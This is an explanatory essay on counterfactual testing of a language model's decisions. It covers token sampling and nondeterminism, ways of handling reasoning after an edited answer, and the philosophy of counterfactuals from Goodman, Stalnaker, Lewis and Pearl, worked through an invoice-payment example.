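# Counterfactual tests of a language model's decisions when the context was written step by step

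## A decision at the end of generated text, and what it means to test it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies use such programs for work that ends in a decision, such as whether to pay an invoice, refund a customer, or invite a job applicant to an interview. The model usually writes a good deal before deciding, such as an answer to a preliminary question or several paragraphs of reasoning. A counterfactual test checks whether an earlier piece of that text affected the decision. The tester changes the piece, for example from "yes" to "no", and sees what the model then decides.

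The test is easy to run but hard to interpret, mostly because a model generates each word partly by chance, and each word affects the ones after it.

### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes all the text so far as input and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text as input until the decoder draws a token that marks the end.

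Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in *The Token Not Taken*. The text so far is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Looking up the order is the most likely continuation, but the decoder will draw a different token in more than a third of runs. An operator can sharpen or flatten these odds by changing the temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. At a temperature of zero, most software skips the draw and takes the top token every time.

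So the same prompt gives different runs mainly because the draws come out differently. That variation is sampling noise. (The network's own arithmetic involves no dice. Given the same text and the same numerical conditions, it produces the same probabilities.)

Each token, once drawn, is part of the input for everything after it. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a chain of conditional probabilities:

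P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Changing t₁ may change every later factor. In practice, even a very small change can alter the outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which are models that issue commands to a computer and receive the results as further text. In one pair of runs on the same software bug, the text was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went on to search a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

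Both of those runs were at temperature zero, so sampling should not have caused any differences. Hydari and Iqbal describe the likely mechanism. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Temperature zero does help a little, by delaying the first difference but not preventing it. For one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56.

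Many of these differences are only in wording, but others change what the model does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared the actions taken across 8,000 runs of four models on 200 questions, and found that ten runs on identical input produced 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions.

### The parts of a transcript

The transcript is all the text of one run: the prompt, any earlier answers, the reasoning and the decision. Bjarnason and colleagues call this a "trajectory" and include the output of outside tools, since those tokens condition later ones as much as the model's own tokens do. The decision is the final output whose causes the tester wants to know. It can be a choice, a verdict or an action such as sending a payment.

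Reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that the model generates leading up to the decision. The model samples it one token at a time, like the rest of its output, even though it reads like a person thinking aloud. An alteration is a change that the tester makes to the prompt or to an earlier answer. The later reasoning is the text that the model wrote between the altered element and the decision.

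Suppose an assistant handles a company's invoices. Its prompt contains an invoice, the supplier's file and an initial question about whether the supplier is verified. The assistant answers "yes" or "no" (A), writes a paragraph of reasoning that is either favourable or unfavourable to payment (R), and then decides whether to pay (Y). Suppose it behaves as follows.

| Answer (A) | Reasoning (R) | Probability of this reasoning after this answer | Probability of payment (Y) after both |
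|---|---|---|---|
| yes | favourable | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| yes | unfavourable | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| no | favourable | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| no | unfavourable | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The answer can affect the decision in more than one way. A "yes" raises the probability of favourable reasoning from 0.3 to 0.8, and favourable reasoning makes payment more likely. The answer is also in the text when the model decides, so it can affect the decision directly. In the two rows with favourable reasoning, the payment probability is 0.9 after "yes" and 0.7 after "no".

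Sorting all reasoning into favourable and unfavourable is a drastic simplification. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens. "Favourable" therefore covers an enormous number of different paragraphs, and in a real transcript they would not all raise the probability of payment by the same amount.

### What to do with the text in between

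Suppose that in one run the assistant answered "yes", wrote "Since the supplier is verified and the amount matches the purchase order, there is no reason to hold this invoice", and paid. To find out whether the "yes" mattered, a tester changes it to "no" in the transcript.

After the tester changes one word, the transcript contains the answer that the supplier is not verified, followed directly by a paragraph beginning "Since the supplier is verified". Such contradictions will be common, because the model generated the later text with the original word as part of its input. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller example, in which a model replies that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple", the remark about the sea no longer makes sense.

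There are four things that the tester can do with the later reasoning.

- Hold it fixed. The old paragraph stays word for word, "since the supplier is verified" included, and the model produces only the decision again.
- Regenerate it. The tester deletes everything after the "no" and lets the model write new reasoning and a new decision, usually many times over. Researchers also call this resampling.
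- Rewrite it to fit. The tester, or another model, edits the paragraph so that it agrees with the new answer ("Although the supplier is not verified, the amount matches the purchase order") and leaves the rest alone.
- Transplant it. The tester takes reasoning that the model wrote under one version of the input and places it after the other version. For example, a paragraph from a run in which the assistant answered "no" might go beneath a "yes".

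Holding the reasoning fixed is in a sense a transplant too, with text taken from the run under test. A tester can also transplant text from other runs, or transplant only part of the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) transplanted part of the reasoning in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, took the opening sentences of the reasoning it wrote, placed them after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue from there.

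All four procedures start with the same change, so "we changed the answer to 'no' and looked at the decision" could describe any of them.

### Running it again

This sort of test can't be done on an individual person, because each patient has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and at most one can be observed. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with a patient named Joyce. If Joyce gets the standard treatment, her doctors will see her live another four years, but they will never see that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the section cites Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) for it. The usual way around it is to compare groups of different people, which gives an average effect but doesn't show the effect on Joyce.

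A language model is much easier to test this way than a person. A clerk who has told a colleague that the supplier is verified remembers saying so, and a tester can't return the clerk to the moment before. Chatzi and colleagues describe the usual kind of model as stateless, meaning that it keeps no internal memory between runs and that only the text carries over from one token to the next. A tester can therefore restore the model to the point just before its answer by giving it the transcript up to there, then run it once with "yes" and once with "no". *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators (2024)* uses this property to build test data for causal inference methods, because with a language model it is possible "to observe both potential outcomes".

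That holds only if both runs use the same version of the model with the same settings. If the assistant looks up the supplier in a live database, the tester also has to record the database's reply and replay it in the second run. Otherwise, the runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Hydari and Iqbal say a repeated run is not the same experiment unless such inputs are frozen or replayed.

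Suppose the tester has taken care of all this. The assistant said "yes" and paid the invoice. The tester changes the answer to "no" and regenerates the rest once, and this time the assistant does not pay. This single re-run is not enough to conclude that the "yes" caused the payment. After "yes", the assistant pays with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so one re-run in five ends without payment even when the earlier text is unchanged. After "no", the assistant still pays with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a tester who happened to get one of those runs would wrongly conclude that the answer made no difference.

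*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for finding rare diseases that match a patient's record, and its evaluation shows how convincing such an accident can look. The system is a chain of model-driven components in which the Diagnostician ranks the candidate diseases and later components check the result or write it up. The evaluation removed the later components one at a time and re-ran everything on 624 patients. Removing them could not affect the ranking, which is finished before they start, but the scores still changed. Without the Narrator, which writes the explanation, the share of patients with the right disease in first place was 2.4 percentage points higher (p = 0.063), which could easily be read as evidence that the Narrator does harm. The scores changed because each re-run called the Diagnostician again, at a temperature of 0.3, and it produced different rankings. A test on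 one invoice is even more vulnerable to such accidents, because it has one case instead of 624.

The obvious remedy is to run each version many times and compare how often the assistant pays. Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims about a reasoning model, and in their main experiments they drew 100 continuations for each sentence they studied. With enough runs, we can estimate the two payment rates, 0.80 and 0.28, as precisely as needed.

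These frequencies describe what the assistant tends to do after each answer, but the person who asked about the invoice may have wanted to know whether the payment would have gone through in that one run, with its particular random draws. Chatzi and colleagues point out that answering this question takes two actions, changing the token and making the decoder behave exactly as it did originally, and that ordinary software provides only for the first. Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, does not achieve the second. When the model restarts from the middle of a transcript, the sequence begins again from its first draw, so the draws no longer line up with the tokens they originally produced. In their example of this problem, they left "blue" unchanged and let the model continue from there, and it wrote "Thanks for asking. Do you also like it?" instead of the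 remark about the sea.

Whether the draws *should* stay the same is a separate question. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about the general version, which is how much else we assume stayed the same when we suppose that one thing had been different.

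## What philosophers say should stay fixed when something is altered

### Goodman's match

"If the assistant had answered no, it would not have paid" is a counterfactual conditional. The part after "if", the antecedent, supposes something that did not happen, and the rest, the consequent, describes what would have followed. The antecedent alone is rarely enough to determine whether the consequent would be true. We also rely on other facts about the case, such as the amount on the invoice, and some of those facts would have been different if the antecedent had been true.

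In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the difficulty of choosing which facts to keep fixed. His example is a dry, well-made match that had oxygen around it but was never struck. We would say that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. But the match did not light, and if we keep that fact, along with the oxygen and the good workmanship, and give up the dryness instead, we reach the silly conclusion that if someone had struck the match, it would have been wet. Both sets of facts are consistent with striking the match, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

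Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent, roughly those that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. This keeps the dryness but not the absence of a flame. Goodman saw that the proposal was circular, because to know which facts would still have held, we already need to know which counterfactuals are true, which is what he had set out to explain.

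The assistant's paragraph beginning "Since the supplier is verified" raises the same problem. By Goodman's test, we may keep it after changing "yes" to "no" only if the assistant would still have written it. Unlike Goodman with his match, a tester can check this by running the model again with "no".

### The closest possible world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, asks how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. His example is a statement in an opinion survey that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Building on a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he proposes a thought experiment in which the person adds the antecedent to their beliefs, changes their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and checks whether the consequent now holds.

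That is a procedure for belief, and Stalnaker wanted an account of truth. So he replaced the set of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things could have been. "If A, then B" is true if B is true in the world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. A selection function *f* picks out this world:

A > B is true in world α exactly when B is true in *f*(A, α).

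Stalnaker requires that A be true in the selected world, and that the function return α itself when A is already true there. He also requires the selections to be consistent with one another. If B′ is true in the world selected for B, and B is true in the world selected for B′, then B and B′ must select the same world. (An extra rule covers impossible antecedents.)

These conditions leave open what counts as a small difference, which Stalnaker thought depended largely on context. Under them, adding a clause to an antecedent can change whether a counterfactual is true. It may be true that a match would light if struck, but false that it would light if struck after a night in water. Similarly, "had the answer been no" and "had the answer been no and the reasoning been the same" can select different worlds, with payment in one and not in the other.

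Under the consistency condition, two antecedents select the same world if each is true in the world selected for the other. Suppose the reasoning would have stayed the same after a "no". Then the world selected for "no" also has the same reasoning, and the world selected for "no and the same reasoning" has a "no", so both antecedents select the same world. Adding "and the same reasoning" therefore makes no difference if the alteration would have left the reasoning alone, but a tester can't assume that in advance.

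David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) gives a rival account, which does not assume that there is always a single closest world. On this account, "if A, then C" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. The two accounts differ when several worlds tie for closest. After a "no", the assistant pays in some runs and not in others. If none of those runs counts as closer than the rest, Stalnaker's function still picks one of them, whereas on Lewis's account both "it would have paid" and "it would not have paid" are false. Lewis's account seems the better fit for a test whose result is a payment rate of 0.28.

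Lewis also defined causation using counterfactuals. One event depends causally on another, separate event if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) summarises the theory as saying that a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect. He uses a chain, rather than requiring direct dependence, partly because a back-up cause can produce the same effect when the original cause is missing.

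### Nixon and the button

"Similar" could mean many things, and the philosopher Kit Fine showed in 1975 that its everyday meaning gives the wrong answer. We would say that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so the theory seems to imply that there would have been no war.

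Lewis replied that we have to work out the relevant kind of similarity from the counterfactuals we already accept, rather than rely on the everyday kind. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are alike either at all times or at none. He also assumed that the launch system works perfectly and that nobody can stop it. Nixon doesn't press the button in the actual world, and Lewis compared four kinds of world in which Nixon does.

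- **One small miracle.** Everything matches the actual world until just before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in violation of the actual laws. He presses the button, the laws hold from then on, and the missiles fly.
- **No miracle.** Nothing ever violates the laws. Under determinism, this world must then differ from ours at every moment, back into the remote past.
- **A second small miracle.** Nixon presses the button as in the first case, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets. There is no war. His fingerprint is still on the button, though, and the click is still on the tape.
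- **A perfect cover-up.** The signal vanishes, and so do the fingerprint, the click, Nixon's memory and the light that carried his image out of the window. History from then on is exactly as it actually was. This takes an enormous number of separate miracles.

War follows in the world with one small miracle, so that world has to come out closest. Lewis got this result by ranking four considerations:

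1. Most important is to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the laws.
2. Next is to make the region of space and time in which the facts match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Next is to avoid even small, local violations.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts has little or no importance, even when the facts matter greatly to us.

The cover-up is ruled out because it needs too many violations, and the miracle-free world because it has no period of perfect match. The vanishing signal requires an extra small violation and produces only approximate similarity.

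Keeping the old paragraph beneath a "no" is rather like making the signal vanish, because the tester steps in a second time to stop the "no" from affecting what the model writes next. The resulting transcript differs from the original by a single word, but that is only approximate similarity, which has little or no importance in Lewis's ranking. So on that ranking, the fact that the assistant wrote the paragraph is a poor reason to keep it. Lewis hesitated between "little" and "no" because some examples suggest that approximate similarity does matter, including one by Sidney Morgenbesser that philosophers usually tell about a coin toss.

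The ranking supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. Lewis openly chose it to match the answers people already accept about cases like Nixon's, so it can't also be independent proof of those answers.

Lewis's analysis also depends on his claim that a small miracle is enough to make history diverge, while only a huge one could return it exactly to its original course, because every event leaves so many traces. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga (2001) argues from the physics of irreversible processes that in many ordinary cases the analysis fails to give the result that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse.

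A transcript makes trouble for the claim in a simpler way. Lewis himself said that the difference between diverging and returning would disappear in a world containing a single atom. A transcript, taken on its own, is not so far from that. When the assistant has just written "no", the text contains exactly one trace of it, and one edit would change it back to "yes". If we applied the ranking to the text alone, the closest world would be one where "no" appears and turns back into "yes" before the model reads it. That buys a perfect match for all the later text at the price of one more small miracle, and it is plainly not what a tester means. (The computer running the model leaves plenty of other traces in its memory and logs, so the ranking may still work for the whole machine.)

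Lewis's paper contains a simpler rule that avoids this. Under this rule, we keep everything the same until shortly before the altered event, make the change with as little other difference as possible, and let the laws determine what follows. He rejected it as a general theory of counterfactuals because it doesn't cover suppositions that have no date, such as kangaroos having no tails, and because it assumes without argument that time travel is impossible. Neither is a problem for a transcript, where the alteration has a definite position and the model writes in only one direction.

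The phrase "shortly before" is meant to prevent absurd jumps. If a match lies a foot from the striking surface until the moment it is struck, it has to cross that foot instantly. Lewis therefore allows a short transition in which the past also differs a little. A tester can replace one token with another without a transition. But if the text just before the answer reads "The certificate is current, so the answer is", a bare "no" is a similar jump, and the tester may want to change that phrase too.

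### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

So far we have held the past fixed, apart from that short transition, but we don't always reason this way. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing, in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

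The second line of thought is backtracking, which supposes that the past was also different, so that the altered event came about naturally. Lewis thought backtracking was acceptable in some contexts, because counterfactuals are vague and the conversation settles what we mean. In his comparison, Caesar in command in the Korean War would have used the atom bomb if we are thinking about his ruthlessness, or catapults if we are thinking about what he knew. Ordinarily we hold the past fixed and assume that Jim would somehow have overcome his pride. An argument like the one above can get us to backtrack for a while, and the wording often shows that we are doing so ("there would *have to have been* no quarrel").

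He set the backtracking reading aside because his theory of causation needs the future to depend on the present without the past depending on it too, and only the ordinary reading provides this. In the invoice example, suppose the assistant ignores its own answer and decides whether to pay entirely from the supplier's file. If we backtrack, we reason that it would have answered "no" only if the file had been different, and that with a different file it would not have paid. The payment then seems to depend on the answer, although the answer had no effect on the payment.

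Some philosophers have defended backtracking, partly because miracles are an odd thing to build into a theory. Jonathan Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, considers banning miracles from the closest worlds whenever the antecedent could have come about lawfully. This would also rule out the world where Nixon's signal vanishes in the wire. But under determinism, the closest worlds would then have a different past all the way back. Lewis credits Bennett himself with pointing out how serious this problem is, since we know far too little about what that past would have been like to say which of the resulting counterfactuals are true.

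### Replacing one mechanism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl found a way to state the ordinary reading that needs no ranking of worlds. In *Causality* (2000), he represents a situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors outside the model. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, retell his best-known example. An officer orders a firing squad to shoot, marksmen B and C both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The equations are:

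- B shoots = the officer gives the order
- C shoots = the officer gives the order
- the prisoner dies = B shoots or C shoots

To work out what would have happened if B had not shot, Pearl infers the background facts from what actually happened, replaces the equation for the altered variable with the supposed value, and recomputes. Here the background fact is that the officer gave the order. We replace B's equation with "B does not shoot" and leave the other two equations as they are. The officer still gives the order, so C still shoots and the prisoner still dies.

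The philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed a method in 2005 that keeps the causal laws and lets the events change. If B always shoots when ordered, then the officer would have given no order had B not shot. C would not have shot either, and the prisoner would have lived. The answer is the opposite if we keep the officer's order and give up B's obedience instead.

Pearl's replaced equation plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. Both break one local regularity, leave the past unchanged and let everything downstream follow. Lewis wanted to explain causation through counterfactuals, so he couldn't assume that we already know what causes what. Pearl instead computes counterfactuals from a causal model, so they are only as good as the model. This is less of a worry than usual for a transcript, because we know from how the program works that each token depends on the text before it and not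 on the text after it.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The intervention alone must set X, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must be independent of the other causes of Y. It doesn't have to be feasible in practice.

Replacing "yes" with "no" in the answer, and changing nothing else, meets these conditions. A tester could instead get the assistant to answer "no" by adding a line to the prompt saying that the supplier looks suspicious. That line would still be in the context when the assistant writes its reasoning and makes its decision. If the assistant then refused to pay, the tester couldn't tell whether the "no" or the added line caused the refusal.

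### When people reason backwards

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) has since formalized backtracking, using the same kind of equations as Pearl. Pearl keeps the background factors fixed and changes an equation, whereas this paper keeps all the equations and changes the background factors. It uses a probability distribution to specify how likely each set of altered factors is, given the actual ones.

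*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from a related model that the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2015. Cooking bacon tends to set off a smoke detector, which tends to annoy the neighbours. The chance that someone cooks bacon on a given day is 0.5, and today all three things happened. If the detector had not gone off, how likely is it that someone had cooked bacon?

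By Pearl's rule, bacon is certain, because silencing the detector doesn't affect whether there is bacon. If we ignore today's events, the probability of bacon on a day when the detector is silent is 0.25 with their numbers. Lucas and Kemp's model gives an answer between these. It sets the probability of each background factor to a weighted average of its probability given today's events and its probability without that information. The weight on today's events is called stability, and with a stability of 0.5 the probability of bacon is 0.389.

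Which of these approaches people take depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Navarre and colleagues reanalysed a 2013 experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, in which 320 people learned about a device wired like the firing squad. They considered what would have happened if component B had been in the opposite state. Some judged the officer's counterpart first and the prisoner's last, and others went in the reverse order. People backtracked more when they judged the officer's counterpart first.

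Navarre and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat their earlier answers as part of the imagined situation. Someone who has just said the prisoner would still have died has reason to think the officer still gave the order. The researchers fitted four models and measured the error of each on conditions left out of the fitting. Random guessing had an error of 83.2.

| Model | Earlier answers carried forward | Each question treated separately |
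|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Pearl's intervention | 72.2 | 77.2 |

Backtracking did better in both columns, but only slightly when the model treated each question separately. In the best model, people kept each earlier answer with probability 0.66.

That model also makes the two ways of reasoning less distinct. Under that model, people always look for an explanation of the altered event but often settle for one nobody can observe, such as marksman B ignoring the order. The officer's order then stays in place, and the answer is the same as under Pearl's rule. Wording may also affect whether people backtrack. Navarre and colleagues cite work by Rips and Edwards in which people backtracked more when they imagined that a component had "not operated" than when they imagined it had "failed". A failure suggests a fault inside the component, so there is no need to look for an earlier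 cause.

Rehder and colleagues taught 47 undergraduates how four hormones in mice affect one another, then had them imagine that a hormone had been "observed to be absent instead of present", a phrase that encourages backtracking. Either Lucas and Kemp's model or the researchers' own new model was the best fit for about 70% of the students, but no model predicted the full range of their judgments.

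These experiments are about how people understand a question, so they can't show which reading is right for finding causes. But they suggest that a manager who asks "would it have paid if it had said no?" may have either reading in mind.

### The invoice under each reading

In the run under test, the assistant answered "yes", wrote favourable reasoning and paid. A tester who supposes that it had answered "no" might mean any of three things.

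| Supposition | What stays as it was | Probability of payment |
|---|---|---|
| The answer had been "no" | everything before the answer | 0.28 |
| The answer had been "no" and the reasoning had been the same | everything before the answer, and the reasoning | 0.7 |
| The answer had been "no" because the supplier's file was different | the way the model responds to text | not given by the example |

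The first reading is forward-looking, and both Lewis's simpler rule and Pearl's method support it. The tester keeps the prompt and the supplier's file and regenerates everything after the "no". The payment rate is then 0.28, as before, compared with 0.80 after a "yes".

Holding the reasoning fixed is the supposition with two parts, and it is legitimate. A second miracle was objectionable in Nixon's case because the supposition didn't require it, but here the supposition includes the old reasoning. In Pearl's method, the tester replaces two equations instead of one. Woodward uses such extra interventions to define a *direct* cause, which makes a difference even when the other variables are held at set values. The probability of payment is 0.7, which should be compared with the 0.9 for a "yes" with favourable reasoning.

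That comparison doesn't answer the simpler question. An assistant's answer could shape its reasoning, and the assistant could then decide from the reasoning alone. In that case, changing "yes" to "no" while holding the reasoning fixed would make no difference to payment. The answer would still matter, because an assistant that had really answered "no" would usually have reasoned its way to a refusal. The two-part supposition is the right one for testing whether the assistant still uses the bare "yes" or "no" once the reasoning is there.

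The backtracking supposition requires a different experiment. The tester would have to write a new supplier's file, perhaps with an expired certificate, and run the assistant from the beginning. The probabilities in the example are all conditional on the original file, so we can't use them to predict the result. This experiment would be a sensible way to find out how the assistant treats unverified suppliers, but it would not isolate the effect of the answer, because the expired certificate would also be in the text when the assistant reasons and decides.

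With a language model, one kind of backtracking leaves the file unchanged. The assistant draws its answer at random from its probabilities, so if "no" had a reasonable chance, a different draw could have produced it without breaking any law or changing any earlier word. The backtracking reading then agrees with the forward-looking one. But if the file clearly states that the supplier is verified, the assistant may almost never answer "no" without intervention. The tester then has to write in the "no", and the model has to continue from an answer it would hardly ever have given.

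## Choosing and writing the alteration

To write an alteration, a tester has to turn a question about some feature, such as whether it matters that the assistant called the supplier verified, into particular words in a transcript. The tester can do this in four steps.

1. Name the feature. "The assistant's answer to the verification question" is precise enough to edit. "The assistant's opinion of the supplier" isn't, because it could mean the answer, the tone of the reasoning, or both.
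2. Change that feature and nothing else. A tester who replaces "yes" with "No, and the bank details worry me" has changed the answer and also added an accusation.
3. Read the altered text from the beginning and check that it still makes sense.
4. Write control edits, which change a similar amount of text but leave the feature alone, and run those too.

Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that changing only one thing often produces text that doesn't make sense.

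### The supplier's file and the model that reads it

Suppose the supplier's file in the prompt contains the lines "The tax certificate is current. Because of this, the purchasing team approved the account." If the tester changes only "is current" to "has expired", the team now seems to have approved the account because the certificate had expired.

*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) gives a protocol for such edits that applies Pearl's three steps to prose. Its example is a text in which Lee Harvey Oswald, probably acting alone, shot President Kennedy, and Kennedy died. The editor takes in these facts and the background they imply, such as Kennedy's public schedule. The editor then imagines that something from outside stops Oswald from shooting, and rewrites only what follows from that. Since nobody else was shooting, Kennedy lives. This question is easily confused with asking what happened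 if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, given that Kennedy died. The answer to that is that someone else shot him, which keeps the death and changes the events that led to it.

Under the protocol, a tester who changes the certificate to expired must also change the approval that followed from it, but must leave the supplier's address unchanged. Connecting words may also need to change, for example from "because of this" to "despite this".

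Language models are not yet reliable at making these edits. Raghavan and colleagues gave eight models 2,377 short scenarios and asked for edits in everyday language, without explaining the protocol. The three flagship models, GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, made a fully correct edit only 53.94% of the time on average. The models were especially prone to changing events that did not depend on the altered one. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules surgery. Asked to rewrite the text as if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact, which made the new recommendation sensible. A similar change to a supplier's file would make the tester test the wrong thing, so a person should check any edits a model writes.

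All of this concerns causes in the world that the file describes. The model that reads the file has different causal connections. They run only forwards through the text, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, but any earlier word can affect any later one, whatever the words are about. In another scenario from Raghavan and colleagues, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Music doesn't affect clouds, so they would have come anyway. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the story with music in the car, it made the sky clear, because the words about music changed what it wrote about the weather.

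A test of the assistant examines connections inside the model, so the tester needs the facts of the described world only to judge whether the altered text makes sense. A tester who alters the assistant's own answer can leave the file unchanged, because calling a supplier unverified does not make its certificate expire.

When the tester alters the file, the right edit depends on the question. To find out how the assistant treats suppliers with expired certificates, the tester should change the approval as well as the certificate. If the assistant then refuses to pay, either change could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the certificate, the tester can keep the approval and reword only the connection between the two facts: "The tax certificate has expired. Despite this, the purchasing team approved the account."

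### Setting a word and observing it

To find out what the assistant does after a "no", the tester can write the "no" into the transcript, or run the assistant many times and look only at the runs in which it wrote "no" itself. Both methods give the same result when the text before the "no" is fixed. In medicine, the equivalent methods often give different results, because patients who choose a treatment differ from those who don't.

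To see why, let *h* be the complete text before the answer, and let s₁, …, sₘ be the tokens after it. In an ordinary run,

P(no, s₁, …, sₘ | h) = P(no | h) × P(s₁ | h, no) × … × P(sₘ | h, no, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

A tester who observes keeps only the runs with a "no", which means dividing by P(no | h). That factor cancels, and what remains is

P(s₁ | h, no) × … × P(sₘ | h, no, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

A tester who sets the answer replaces the random draw at that position with a fixed "no", so the factor P(no | h) becomes 1. The program computes the other factors from the text and has no record of whether a person or the decoder wrote the "no", so those factors don't change and the result is the same product.

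The argument assumes that the draws are independent. If the random number that produced the "no" also influenced later draws, we could learn something about those draws from a "no" the model drew but not from one we wrote in. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a causal model of generation that fits this assumption, in which each token depends on the preceding text and on random noise. The language model must also have some chance of writing "no" after *h*, or we could never observe one there. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but many decoders discard the least likely tokens before drawing.

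The text *h* also has to be complete and the same in every run. Suppose a tester skips the experiment and uses a log of past invoices instead. The assistant will have answered "no" mostly when the file was bad, and a bad file also directly makes payment less likely. Suppose half the files are good, like the one in our example, and half are bad because they contain an expired certificate. The assistant answers "no" to 10% of the good files and 90% of the bad ones. After a "no", it pays 28% of the time with a good file and 4% with a bad one. Nine in ten of the logged "no" answers then come from bad files, so the payment rate after a "no" in the log is 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.064. If the tester instead writes "no" into every transcript, half the files are still bad, and the rate is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.16.

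This applies a general rule in causal inference, which *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) describes as averaging over the natural distribution of a variable's causes while replacing the variable's own value with the one the tester has set. Here, the files keep their natural proportions and only the answer changes.

### When the feature is a meaning

A tester may want to know what happens when the assistant's reasoning expresses doubt about the supplier. Unlike "no", which is a single token, doubt can be expressed by thousands of different sentences, and they don't all have the same effect.

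In our example, the assistant pays with probability 0.4 when a "yes" is followed by unfavourable reasoning. Suppose that three quarters of these unfavourable paragraphs contain only a mild reservation ("a second reference would have been nice"), after which the assistant pays half the time. The other quarter contain a specific problem ("the bank details do not match the file"), after which it pays one time in ten. The average is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. Three testers could then each report that they had measured the effect of doubt, but get different results. One who observes doubt gets 0.4, one who sets it by writing in the sentence about bank details gets 0.1, and one who sets it by writing in the sentence about a second reference gets 0.5.

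In symbols, the tester who observes computes

P(pay | h, doubt) = Σ P(s | h, doubt) × P(pay | h, s)

where the sum runs over every text *s* that expresses doubt. The weights P(s | h, doubt) come from the model's own habits. A tester who sets doubt has to supply the weights, and writing a single sentence gives that sentence all the weight. The two results are sure to agree only if the tester uses the model's own weights.

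Comparing different contexts raises a further problem, because the context influences both whether the model expresses a concept and what it writes next. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) treats this as a back-door path, where two things are associated because something else affects both. Setting the concept removes the context's influence on it. The paper's formula for the next word then averages over the model's internal representations of texts that have the chosen concept.

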